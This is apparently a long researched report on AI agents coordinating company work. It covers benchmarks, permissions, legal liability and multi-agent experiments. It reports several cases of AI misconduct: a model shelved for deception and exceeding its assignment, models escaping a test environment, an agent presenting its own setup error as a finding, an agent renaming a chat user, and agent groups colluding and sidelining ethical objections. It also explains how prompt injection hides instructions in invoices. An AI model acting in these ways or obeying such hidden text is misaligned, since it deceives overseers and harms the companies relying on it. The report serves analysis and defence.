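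Estimates like that require judgment, and METR's evaluators have repeatedly seen models judge poorly. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

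In the November update, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's staff, who found none of the designs useful. Models' work on such tasks had still improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above" it for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Newsroom America also reports that OpenAI's models did worse on real assignments from OpenAI employees than on METR's original tasks.

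### Tests closer to office work

TheAgentCompany, which Xu, Song and colleagues published in December 2024, looks the most like an organization. It is a simulated software firm with shared files, a project tracker and a chat program in which language models play the colleagues. Its 175 tasks include programming, finance, human resources and administration. The best agent completed 24 percent of them at first and 30 percent by May 2025. One agent couldn't find the right person in the chat program, so it renamed another user to match. These scores are too old to show what agents could do in late 2026.

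Three newer tests cover a wider range of work but don't involve working with colleagues. Brand and Burnham (2026) compared the tests' designs in February in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

| Test | Tasks | Average time a person needs | Best score at launch | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, mostly design and multimedia | 29 hours | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |
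| GDPval | 1,320 assignments from 44 occupations | 7 hours | 48% (September 2025) | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | 24% (January 2026) | 30% (February 2026) |

Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety developed the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on projects from the freelance platform Upwork. An agent succeeds if its work is at least as good as what the client originally paid for. Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) reported the first results, in which the best agent succeeded at only 2.5 percent of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had succeeded at 15.8 percent, or 38 of 240. The projects took people an average of 29 hours, but a few very long ones raise that figure, and the median is about 11.5 hours, according to Scale AI.

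Some of the improvement came from giving agents more time and resources, not from better models. The first agents had an hour per project and little of the software they needed, while Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, a critic and a budget of $150. The distinction hardly matters to a company, which can give its own agents the same resources. But part of the gain was a one-time correction, so scores may not rise sixfold again in the next year. Projects also had to be suitable for judging by eye or ear, so a high score would be better evidence of what agents can do for design studios than for insurance companies.

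The tasks in OpenAI's GDPval are closer to normal office work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a customer's quote from a price list. Experts compare the agent's file with a professional's, without further contact with the agent or the professional. GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 74 percent consists of 60 percent wins and 14 percent ties. Several stronger models have come out since February, so the best score is probably higher now.

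In Mercor's APEX-Agents benchmark, an agent has to find its material among duplicates and files from unrelated projects. A typical task is to work out which employees of a food manufacturer are most ready for a digital training program. These tasks take people less than a third as long as GDPval's, but agents succeeded at far fewer of them. The comparison is imperfect because Mercor deliberately made its tasks hard for models and scored the answers differently. Still, it suggests that clutter causes agents more trouble than task length does, and companies' shared drives are more cluttered than the files attached to GDPval's tasks.

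Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, ran the most demanding of these tests on its own work. It gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, drafting short research reports and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that each agent had its own Google account, about as much background as a new employee, and one attempt without human help.

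*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that work by the two best agents, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back every piece if an employee had handed it in. The agents probably also met the easier criteria more often than the hard ones.

One of the mistakes shows how an early error can spoil a long job. In a trial experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. The later steps may have been sound, but they relied on a faulty setup, and a reader of the report would have had no obvious reason to suspect a problem.

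In November Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, so the best benchmark results didn't carry over to the daily work of one small institute.

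### What the tests leave out

None of these tests covers a process that crosses several real departments. The agent gets one set of instructions and hands in one set of files, and nobody in another department has to accept the result. Brand and Burnham note that the tasks also leave out a company's policies and strategy. An agent might write an otherwise excellent quote for medical equipment with a discount that the finance director banned last week.

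The tests don't last for months either. A 29-hour project consists of 29 hours of work, without the long waits involved in the pump's price change. An agent handling that change has to resume the job weeks after the notices go out and find out what has changed. Experiments in which agents run a small shop last for weeks or longer, but they don't test coordination between departments because the shop has none.

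Goals also stay fixed in the tests. In a company, a competitor may cut its prices in November and make the $430 price that everybody approved in October a bad idea. An agent that carried out its original instructions perfectly would then do harm. It needs to notice the change, work out which finished steps are now worthless and ask the right person for a new decision.

People in companies also ignore messages, give vague answers and protect their budgets. METR points out that none of its tasks involve conversation with a person, although most work that takes months depends on collaboration. It is therefore unclear what a three-year time horizon would mean. The agent might be able to replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole job alone, and METR's tasks could not show which.

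### The last percentage points

Agents could become reliable enough for this work sooner than a score of 65 percent suggests. If a task has ten independent criteria, an agent that meets each one 90 percent of the time will meet all ten in only 35 percent of attempts. At 99 percent per criterion, it will meet all ten in 90 percent of attempts. When average scores are already high, a rise of a few points can therefore turn a task that agents usually fail into one they usually complete. Epoch had to drop a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and the institute now partly automates that step.

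To complete chains of work twice as long, an agent has to cut its error rate per step by about half. If time horizons reflect error rates in this way, going from 99 to 99.9 percent reliability per step requires the time horizon to double a little over three times. That would take about a year at the recent pace and two years at the older one, both within Suleyman's three years. METR expects time horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend, since those at 50 and 80 percent reliability have.

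AI has also improved at work outside programming. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how AI did on over 6,000 text-based work tasks. It found broad, continuous progress, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. AI could still go quickly from failing to succeeding at individual tasks, as long as this happens at different times for different tasks.

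Self-driving cars are the obvious reason to doubt the forecast. They have to handle rare situations safely, and in METR's 2025 comparison the time horizon of Tesla's system doubled about every 20 months, while time horizons for software and reasoning doubled every two to six months. Labs can train models quickly on tasks where a program can check the answer, but a program can't check work such as estimating lost orders.

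Fewer failures may also save less work than expected. METR argues that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer. If a coordinator used to spend five minutes correcting each of 20 obvious mistakes and now spends 15 minutes on each of ten subtle ones, the better agent adds 50 minutes to her work. People also get worse at spotting mistakes that have become rare.

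An agent's reliability is hard to measure once it exceeds 98 or 99 percent. A company can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent if it sees 300 cases go through without a mistake, but not if one of them fails. The optimistic argument is strongest for work like an order desk, which may handle 300 cases in a morning, because the company can measure the agents, fix what goes wrong and measure again within a week. A manufacturer that changes its list prices once a year can test the contract checks on its 1,400 customers, but it would need 300 years to test the whole process this way, so its managers will have to decide whether to trust the agents without knowing how often they fail.

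## Identity, permissions and responsibility

Managers already depend on employees whose error rates they don't know. They limit the damage from mistakes by restricting what each person may do. A new buyer, for example, may be allowed to order office supplies but not to make large purchases. Companies can restrict agents in the same way, and they have to, because coordinating work requires someone with the authority to commit money, release data and settle disputes.

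At the American manufacturer, the argument over the 25 percent price cut ended because the vice-president had the authority to end it. More analysis hadn't persuaded the sales department. An AI agent with the same analysis but without that authority could have offered an opinion but couldn't have ended the argument.

### One payment and two agents

Suppose 212 customers have a right to notice of the new pump price, and a mailing firm charges $30 to print and deliver each registered letter. The pricing manager asks her pricing agent to arrange the mailing, which then asks the finance department's payments agent to pay the firm $6,360.

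The pricing agent logs in under its own identity. If it used the manager's password, the records would show she had done everything herself, and IT couldn't lock the agent out without locking her out too. Authentication means proving who is making a request, and authorization, which is the harder part here, means deciding what that requester may do.

The manager may spend up to $20,000 per order, but she permits her agent to pay only this one firm, and at most $7,000, by November 2, the last day for sending the notices. In practice the permission is a token, a short digital document that the company's identity service signs so that other programs can detect a forgery. The limit has to cover the total as well as each payment. Otherwise, an agent stuck in a loop could make a $6,360 payment every minute, each within the limit, and spend $381,600 in an hour.

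Accountants also insist on separation of duties, which means that whoever requests a payment can't approve it. A finance supervisor therefore approves this one. The audit record of the payment might look like this:

| October 28 | Who acts | What happens | On what authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:02 | Pricing manager | Asks the pricing agent to have 212 letters sent | Her budget, up to $20,000 per order |
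| 9:03 | Pricing agent | Requests $6,360 for the mailing firm | The manager's permission: one firm, $7,000, until November 2 |
| 9:04 | Payments agent | Checks that the firm is an approved supplier and that the invoice matches the order | Finance department rules |
| 11:40 | Finance supervisor | Approves the payment | May approve up to $25,000 that somebody else requested |
| 11:41 | Payments agent | Pays the firm and cancels the permission | The supervisor's approval |

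The two agents needed about two minutes, and the letters waited more than two and a half hours for the supervisor. A company that wants people to handle only exceptions will be tempted to let the payments agent approve small amounts. This keeps requests and approvals formally separate, but agents that run on the same model may make the same mistakes, and if the pricing manager can give instructions to both, she can approve her own requests.

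### When an agent has wider access than the person asking

The payments agent has to see every supplier's bank details and move large sums. The pricing manager isn't allowed to do either. But if the payments agent does whatever the pricing agent asks, the manager can use the pricing agent to reach everything the payments agent can, although nobody gave her that access.

Computer scientists know this as the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 article by Norm Hardy, *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its debugging output under a name that happened to be that of the company's billing file in the same directory. The compiler overwrote the bills because it had checked only its own permission, not the user's.

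Agents can leak information in less obvious ways than a lost file. Suppose a sales manager who isn't allowed to see salaries asks a planning agent for a department's annual payroll in March and again in April. The total falls from $840,000 to $745,000, and one person has left in between. The sales manager now knows that this person earned $95,000, although each total was harmless by itself.

A strict remedy is to let a request go ahead only if every person and agent in the chain is allowed to carry it out. If *M*, *A* and *B* are the sets of actions that the manager, her agent and the payments agent may take, then the permitted actions are those in all three sets, *M* ∩ *A* ∩ *B*. This rule would have protected Hardy's billing file. It would also stop most coordination, because departments exist largely to do things for people who aren't allowed to do them themselves. The pricing manager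 has no right to send a bank transfer, so the rule would block her $6,360 payment.

The company therefore needs a second kind of rule, about what each department may ask another to do. With eight departments, each able to send requests to the other seven, ten kinds of request per pairing in each direction make 560 rules. People who work together know most of these rules without writing them down, and they make exceptions when a customer is waiting. An agent needs the rules in writing, and somebody has to update them after every reorganization.

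### Products that register agents

In 2026 companies could buy software for part of this. Microsoft (2025) announced Agent 365, a system for managing a company's agents, in November 2025, and general sales began on May 1, 2026. The system provides a registry, access control, visualization, interoperability and security. The registry is meant to list every agent in the organization, including those employees built or brought in themselves.

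Each agent gets an Entra Agent ID, an identity in the service many companies already use for employee accounts. According to Licensing School's *Agent 365 GA announcement* (2026), Microsoft charges $15 a month for each human user, and the price covers all agents acting on that person's behalf. For 5,000 users that comes to $900,000 a year, less than the manufacturer spent on one annual price change. Charging per user also implies that each agent works for a particular person. That suits the pricing agent, but an agent that moves orders between sales, finance and the warehouse doesn't obviously act for any one employee.

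Microsoft was still reorganizing Agent 365 when it went on sale. *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365*, a notice to administrators, announced that the agent registry would move out of the Entra administration pages. Customers who had registered agents through the old programming interface would have to register them again through a new one.

OpenAI launched a competing platform, Frontier, on February 5, 2026. Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026) describes it as a way for large companies to build, deploy and manage fleets of agents connected to their existing systems. Frontier, too, gives each agent an identity with specific permissions, and it connects customer databases and internal applications in a shared layer that agents can read. The Decoder reported that Frontier was available only to selected customers at launch and that OpenAI did not disclose its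 price. On its own page, quoted in TechInformed's *OpenAI launches Frontier to manage enterprise AI agents*, OpenAI promises access limited "to exactly what each task requires" and actions that are "visible and auditable".

These descriptions come from the vendors, and a buyer would also want to know how many unauthorized actions the controls stop and how many legitimate ones they block. Granting "exactly what each task requires" is difficult because somebody has to know what the task requires before the agent starts. That is easy for the mailing, but if an agent has to find out why deliveries to one customer keep arriving late, nobody can say in advance which files it will need, so an administrator will probably grant too much access.

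In its sales material, Microsoft (2026) warned that when an agent can use tools, read data and deal with other agents, any helpful workflow can turn into "over-privileged actions in seconds". The warning helps Microsoft sell Agent 365, but the payments agent shows that it is correct.

A common standard would help companies whose agents come from several suppliers, but work on one has only begun. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body. They proposed a project to adapt for AI agents the methods that companies use for employees' accounts. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the draft consists mostly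 of questions, such as how an organization should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with little supervision.

NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to the program entry for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a November conference talk on the feedback and NIST's next steps. In late 2026, agents from different companies could exchange messages in a widely supported format, while NIST was still consulting on how one agent should establish what another may do. The A2A protocol's signed agent cards confirm who published an agent, but not that the pricing manager may spend $7,000. NIST's guidance could well come out before February 2029, but companies would then need time to implement it.

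### Instructions hidden in documents

All these controls are designed for an agent that is trying to do what its user asked. An outsider without access to the company's systems may be able to redirect the agent by putting instructions where it will read them. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text. An ordinary program keeps the two separate, so if a spreadsheet cell contains the words "pay this invoice twice", the spreadsheet just displays them. A model is trained to follow instructions, and it has to infer from wording and position which sentences come from its user and which are part of a document. Developers make attacks harder by training models to make this distinction and by marking outside text as untrusted. These measures don't provide the guarantee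 that a permission check does, because the model still has to infer where an instruction came from and is sometimes wrong.

Suppose an agent reads invoices for the finance department, and one supplier's invoice contains a line, too pale for a person to notice, saying that the supplier has changed banks. The agent may record the new account number as a fact without breaking into any system or exceeding its limits. The next payment would then go to the wrong account under the correct supplier's name, and the audit record would show an authorized agent doing routine work.

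Links between agents make this worse, partly because the source of information gets lost as agents pass it on. The payments agent may scrutinize an invoice from outside, but it receives a message from a colleague's agent with a valid signature, which proves who sent the message but not where the account number came from. Agents in the Salesforce tests also accepted one another's claims without checking them, so a wrong account number would probably pass through the whole chain.

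Links between agents also combine permissions that the company had kept apart. The developer Simon Willison uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that reads untrusted text, has access to private data and can send messages out. An attacker can hide instructions in the text that make such an agent find private data and send it to them. A careful company would give no single agent all three abilities, and a review of each agent on its own would find nothing wrong. But the agents have all three as a team if one reads incoming mail, another searches the contracts, a third writes to customers, and each does what the others ask.

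The most reliable defenses do not depend on the model's judgment. A program can refuse any change to a supplier's bank account until a person has telephoned the supplier on the number already on file. A company can also give the agent that reads outside documents no means of acting, and let it pass on only fixed fields such as an amount and a date. Each of these measures limits the free exchange between agents that was supposed to speed up the company.

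### The Binance theft

In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and used one of its own AI tools during the theft. The attack, which Binance described in a report on November 3, shows how an attacker can collect pieces of authority from several people.

The attack on Binance began in June, when an engineer on the team responsible for its wallets downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, reports that Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers knew what this engineer and his colleagues did. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job, about a fake position. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview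 led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that this second engineer downloaded a coding test containing malware after interviews that included a video call with the supposed chief executive.

On October 20 the attackers used his computer and an internal AI tool to take over the machines of two wallet developers. One of them held a token that let its owner deploy software on the company's servers. On October 29 the attackers logged on to the second developer's computer, used the first developer's credentials and started a malicious script. Within four minutes they had moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five wallets.

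Stopping them took much longer. Binance had to build new procedures for withdrawing authorizations during the theft, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), and the last unauthorized transfer came almost four hours after the first. Binance and others froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

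Binance hasn't explained in detail what the AI tool did. The published accounts don't mention hidden instructions, so the case is evidence about misused access rather than prompt injection. An engineer outside the wallet team could apparently use a tool that had access to the wallet developers' computers, the same problem as with the payments agent. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests it considered them part of the cause.

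The pricing manager's token specified one supplier, one amount and a final date, whereas the developer's stolen token worked from a colleague's computer and was broad enough to run the attackers' software beside the system that signs transfers. Ori Segal, who heads the security company Cybore, called it an over-broad permission in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He also said the other steps were classic and that "none of it required a model". Segal sells security software, but here he plays down the AI angle that would help him sell it.

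Attackers this patient might have found another way in. They took over the developers' machines nine days before the theft, and a complete audit record would have helped during that time only if somebody had read it. Requiring approval from someone outside the wallet team would have been a better obstacle, because the attackers would have had to compromise one more person, in a department they hadn't studied.

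### Whether agents keep to their authority

People misused a tool at Binance, but agents may also exceed their authority with no attacker involved. The clearest public evidence comes from GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October. On September 28, 2026, the company confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assignment without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

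Kanchwala (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, falling short on staying within its authorized scope and on reporting its work to users. OpenAI had built it to handle complex tasks with less supervision. The two weaknesses are a bad combination for an agent that coordinates work, because a manager can't undo an unauthorized step that a false report hides.

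OpenAI found the problem before customers did and accepted a commercial loss, which reflects well on its testing. But the newer model was worse than the older one at staying within its authority, so companies can't assume that this improves as models get better at other things. A bank that replaces its model every few months would have to test this each time. It also shouldn't let agents write the audit record; the payment system and the database have to record each call themselves.

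OpenAI also says in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models got out of a test environment and into another company's systems during security tests with reduced safeguards.

Microsoft has drafted a Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models that Suleyman's division trains. The draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, THE Journal reported in September 2026 (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). It says a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training at the time, but a revised version is supposed to guide development from 2027.

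If the training works, it will make agents safer but, for a while, less useful as coordinators. An agent that finds the head of IT on vacation and the programmer's calendar closed would stop and report failure, while a resourceful human coordinator would find somebody else to ask. A person would have to handle each of these failures. Some would reveal rules that made no sense, which companies could then change.

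Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has argued for controls that don't depend on the model's character. According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (October 2026), he thinks companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or fall under someone else's influence, and an authorized person should always be able to stop it mid-task. Banks have handled traders this way for decades, with limits, second signatures and compulsory vacations during which a colleague reviews their books.

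The comparison is a good one, though Nadella's company sells the controls. But it doesn't address what happens when work is stopped partway. If somebody halts the pump's price change after the web shop has switched to $430 but before the invoicing software has, customers will order at one price and be billed at another. A stop button needs an orderly way to undo or finish the half-done work. At Binance, even withdrawing permissions took hours.

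### Who answers when an agent commits the company

The law doesn't recognize an AI agent as a person, so nobody can sue it or collect damages from it. The company that uses it is generally responsible for what it does. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided such a case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in February 2024. The airline's website chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterward. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, didn't allow this.

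Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told a customer. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned information given carelessly, not a contract made by software.

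Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, in force in 49 American states, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. If the manufacturer's sales agent agrees with a customer's purchasing agent to keep the pump's price at $400 until June, the company may have to honor the agreement even if it exceeds the sales agent's internal limit. A company is often bound by an employee's promise if an outsider could reasonably believe the employee was entitled to make it. Courts may well reason similarly about software agents, though few have had to.

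In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a dispute over trading programs that had exchanged one cryptocurrency for another at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on Quoine's platform. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and the court held that this breached its contract. To decide whether anyone had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer knew and intended when he wrote the program, since the program could only follow his rules. Nobody specifies a language model's offers in advance, so a court would have to consider someone else's knowledge, most likely that of the manager who assigned the agent its task or of anyone who noticed the odd price and kept quiet.

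A California law in force since January 1, 2026 prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that the system caused the harm or that anyone was careless. The contract between a company and its software supplier largely determines how they split the loss, and suppliers usually cap what they will pay.

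Somebody inside the company also has to answer for each decision, but naming that person achieves little if she can't examine what she approves. A supervisor who approves 500 agent requests in an eight-hour day has 58 seconds for each. She will catch a payment of $6 million to an unknown firm, but not a wrong notice period. Companies can instead hold managers responsible for the rules and limits they give an agent, and have them check a sample of the results. That would allow for the weaker reading of Suleyman's forecast, because routine requests could move between departments without individual signatures.

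Company law conflicts with the stronger reading only at board level. Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are incorporated, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person. Directors could still delegate setting budgets and settling disputes between departments to agents, but they would remain responsible for overseeing this work and would have to explain to shareholders why they had trusted agents with a decision such as the 25 percent price cut.

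## How groups of agents behave

Even if every agent involved in the pump's price change stayed within its permissions, the company could get a result that nobody wanted. Suppose a large customer threatens to leave. The sales agent holds the customer's price at $400 until June, the service agent takes 10 percent off its spare parts, and the finance agent gives it 90 days to pay instead of 30. Each agent is authorized to make its offer to keep the customer, but together the offers may cost more than the customer brings in.

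A group can also do better than its members. A second agent may catch the first one's mistake, and ten agents will try more approaches to a problem than one. Tests of a single agent can't predict whether a group will do better or worse, because that depends on how the agents divide responsibility, whether their targets are compatible and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

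*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report, sorts group failures into three categories. In miscoordination, agents want the same outcome but fail to achieve it, as with the three offers to one customer. In conflict, agents with different goals work against each other. In collusion, agents cooperate when they shouldn't.

An experiment from September 2026 appears to show miscoordination on a larger scale. In a simulated town economy run by 100 agents, a jump in tourist demand raised business revenue, but wages barely moved and very few menu prices changed, even though the agents were mostly able to complete their transactions. Neely (2026), in *When a town of AI agents cannot coordinate*, compares this to large companies where a change in demand gets stuck between sales, finance and operations. Companies run by people can also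 be slow to change prices, but the American manufacturer had a reason to be slow because each revision was expensive, while an agent can rewrite a menu for almost nothing.

Reasonable targets can cause conflict between agents in a company. If the pricing agent and the payroll agent both need the same programmer in December, and the company judges each by its own deadline, both will mark their requests as urgent. The head of IT then can't use the label to rank the requests, and someone has to sort them out by hand.

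Agents can collude without a secret agreement when each one's leniency makes the other's target easier to reach. Suppose a purchasing agent has a savings target and an inspection agent has a target for avoiding production delays. The purchasing agent buys cheaper pump seals, and the inspection agent accepts those of doubtful quality. Both meet their targets, and the pumps start leaking a year later. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports experiments in which pricing agents for competing firms settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had instructed them to collude.

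Fixing one kind of failure can make another more likely. The three agents with the unhappy customer needed to exchange more messages, while the purchasing and inspection agents should probably exchange fewer.

### When every agent is a copy

A vote among many agents has the same weakness as a single checker that shares the worker's model. If nine reviewers each judge a contract clause correctly 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about 0.1 percent of the time. If the reviewers are instead copies of one model, and half of each copy's errors come from a misreading they all share, the majority will be wrong about 5 percent of the time, and 100 copies would do no better.

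Shared preferences can also cause problems. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz tested shopping agents in November 2026 and found that 73 percent of the time, a product chosen by one agent was also chosen by at least one other, according to EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds*. This agreement may be reasonable, since good products should be chosen often, and more specific requests changed some of the choices. But if every department's purchasing agent prefers the same supplier, one late delivery can delay work across the whole company.

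### A consulting firm made of agents

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team of well-behaved agents behaves at least as well as one of them alone. They gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a group running on the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic.

One group of agents formed a consulting firm, with managers, specialists and interns that emailed each other. The firm received ten requests from invented clients, each modeled on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. One client wanted to increase a regional bank's market share and profit margin. That request was modeled on the case of Countrywide Financial, which had pursued those aims through discriminatory lending and paid $335 million to settle.

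The other group was a software team with two tasks. It had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. It also had to build a news recommendation system that maximized views, using data in which false articles tended to get more views.

A language model graded the consulting proposals on business value and on ethics, measured by how closely they followed the principles Anthropic publishes for its models. Groups of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored higher on business value than single agents but lower on ethics, by an average of 2.92 points on a seven-point scale. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals received a perfect ethics score. Without refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. Human raters, who didn't know which proposals came from groups,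 found a similar difference in a sample of 74, giving single agents 0.72 and groups 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The recorded messages suggest two causes. First, when a manager agent divided the job, its instructions for each part tended to leave out ethical limits. An agent that only calculates a loan's profit, unlike a single agent that sees the whole plan, has little reason to ask which applicants the bank will turn away. Second, some agents in the consulting groups objected, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them.

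On the software team, one agent came up with a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked another to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced program itself, but it deferred to the first and approved the strategy without mentioning the contradiction. Shen and colleagues compare this to diffusion of responsibility in people, where each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. An insurer could have the same problem if one agent has to speed up claims handling, another has to reduce payouts, and each assumes that a third is checking whether customers hear about their right to appeal.

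The researchers also sampled 90 differently organized consulting firms of three to 16 agents, including hierarchies and flat groups. The structure made little difference, so a company probably can't solve the problem by reorganizing its agents.

A newer model helped more. The table shows groups' scores minus single agents' scores, both on scales from 0 to 1, for Opus 4.1 and its successor, Opus 4.5.

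| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| News recommendations | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 |

In consulting and sepsis treatment, the difference in ethics between groups and single agents almost disappeared, but so did the groups' business advantage. Much of that advantage had probably come from proposing things that a single agent wouldn't. In news recommendations, single agents and groups became more careful by the same amount with Opus 4.5, so groups stayed as far behind single agents as before.

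The effect also depends on whose models a company uses. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in groups, and groups of GPT-5-mini agents did badly at business because they often failed to format emails correctly. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with models from late 2026, so the difference could now be smaller or larger. Because the difference varied so much between tasks, a company would have to test its agents as a team on its own work.

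### Agents that buy and sell

Agents also have to deal with agents that represent someone else, such as a supplier or another department. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market of such agents. In the larger version, 100 customer agents looked for a restaurant or a contractor among 300 business agents, asked questions, received offers and paid.

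The researchers measured a customer's gain as

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*,

where *V* is what the order is worth to the customer, *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. They set *V* at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $15 on average, its value is $30. An agent that buys it for $13 gains $17 for its customer, but if the customer asked for parking and the restaurant has none, the customer loses $13.

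When agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found.

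Depending on the model and the market, the agents also accepted the first proposal between 60 and 100 percent of the time and almost never the third. Businesses in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from improving their offers. In a company, an agent that assigns the programmer's time in December might give it to whichever department asks first. An ordinary program could prevent this by collecting requests until Friday and presenting them to the agent together.

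In the closest experiment published in 2026, Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then negotiated over real goods for a week without asking them anything further. In the run whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, one of which left a man with a second copy of a snowboard he already owned.

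In two other runs, each person was randomly assigned either the powerful Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5 as their agent. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, large differences given the median price of $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance.

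If a company's sales department buys a better model than its finance department does, sales may win more of the negotiations between their agents without finance noticing. The company can avoid this by giving both departments the same model, but then their agents also share that model's errors.

### A shop with an agent as chief executive

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, put one agent in charge of another. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) began with a single agent, Claudius, running a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes well below cost.

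In the second phase, Claudius got newer models, better tools and a second agent, Seymour Cash, as its chief executive. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Much of the generosity shifted to refunds and store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale. Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits.

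The shop started to make money, though Anthropic suspected this was in spite of the chief executive. Claudius and Cash ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to sign it until another employee told them that a 1958 law bans trading in onion futures. The agents also sometimes chatted all night, congratulating each other on "eternal transcendence".

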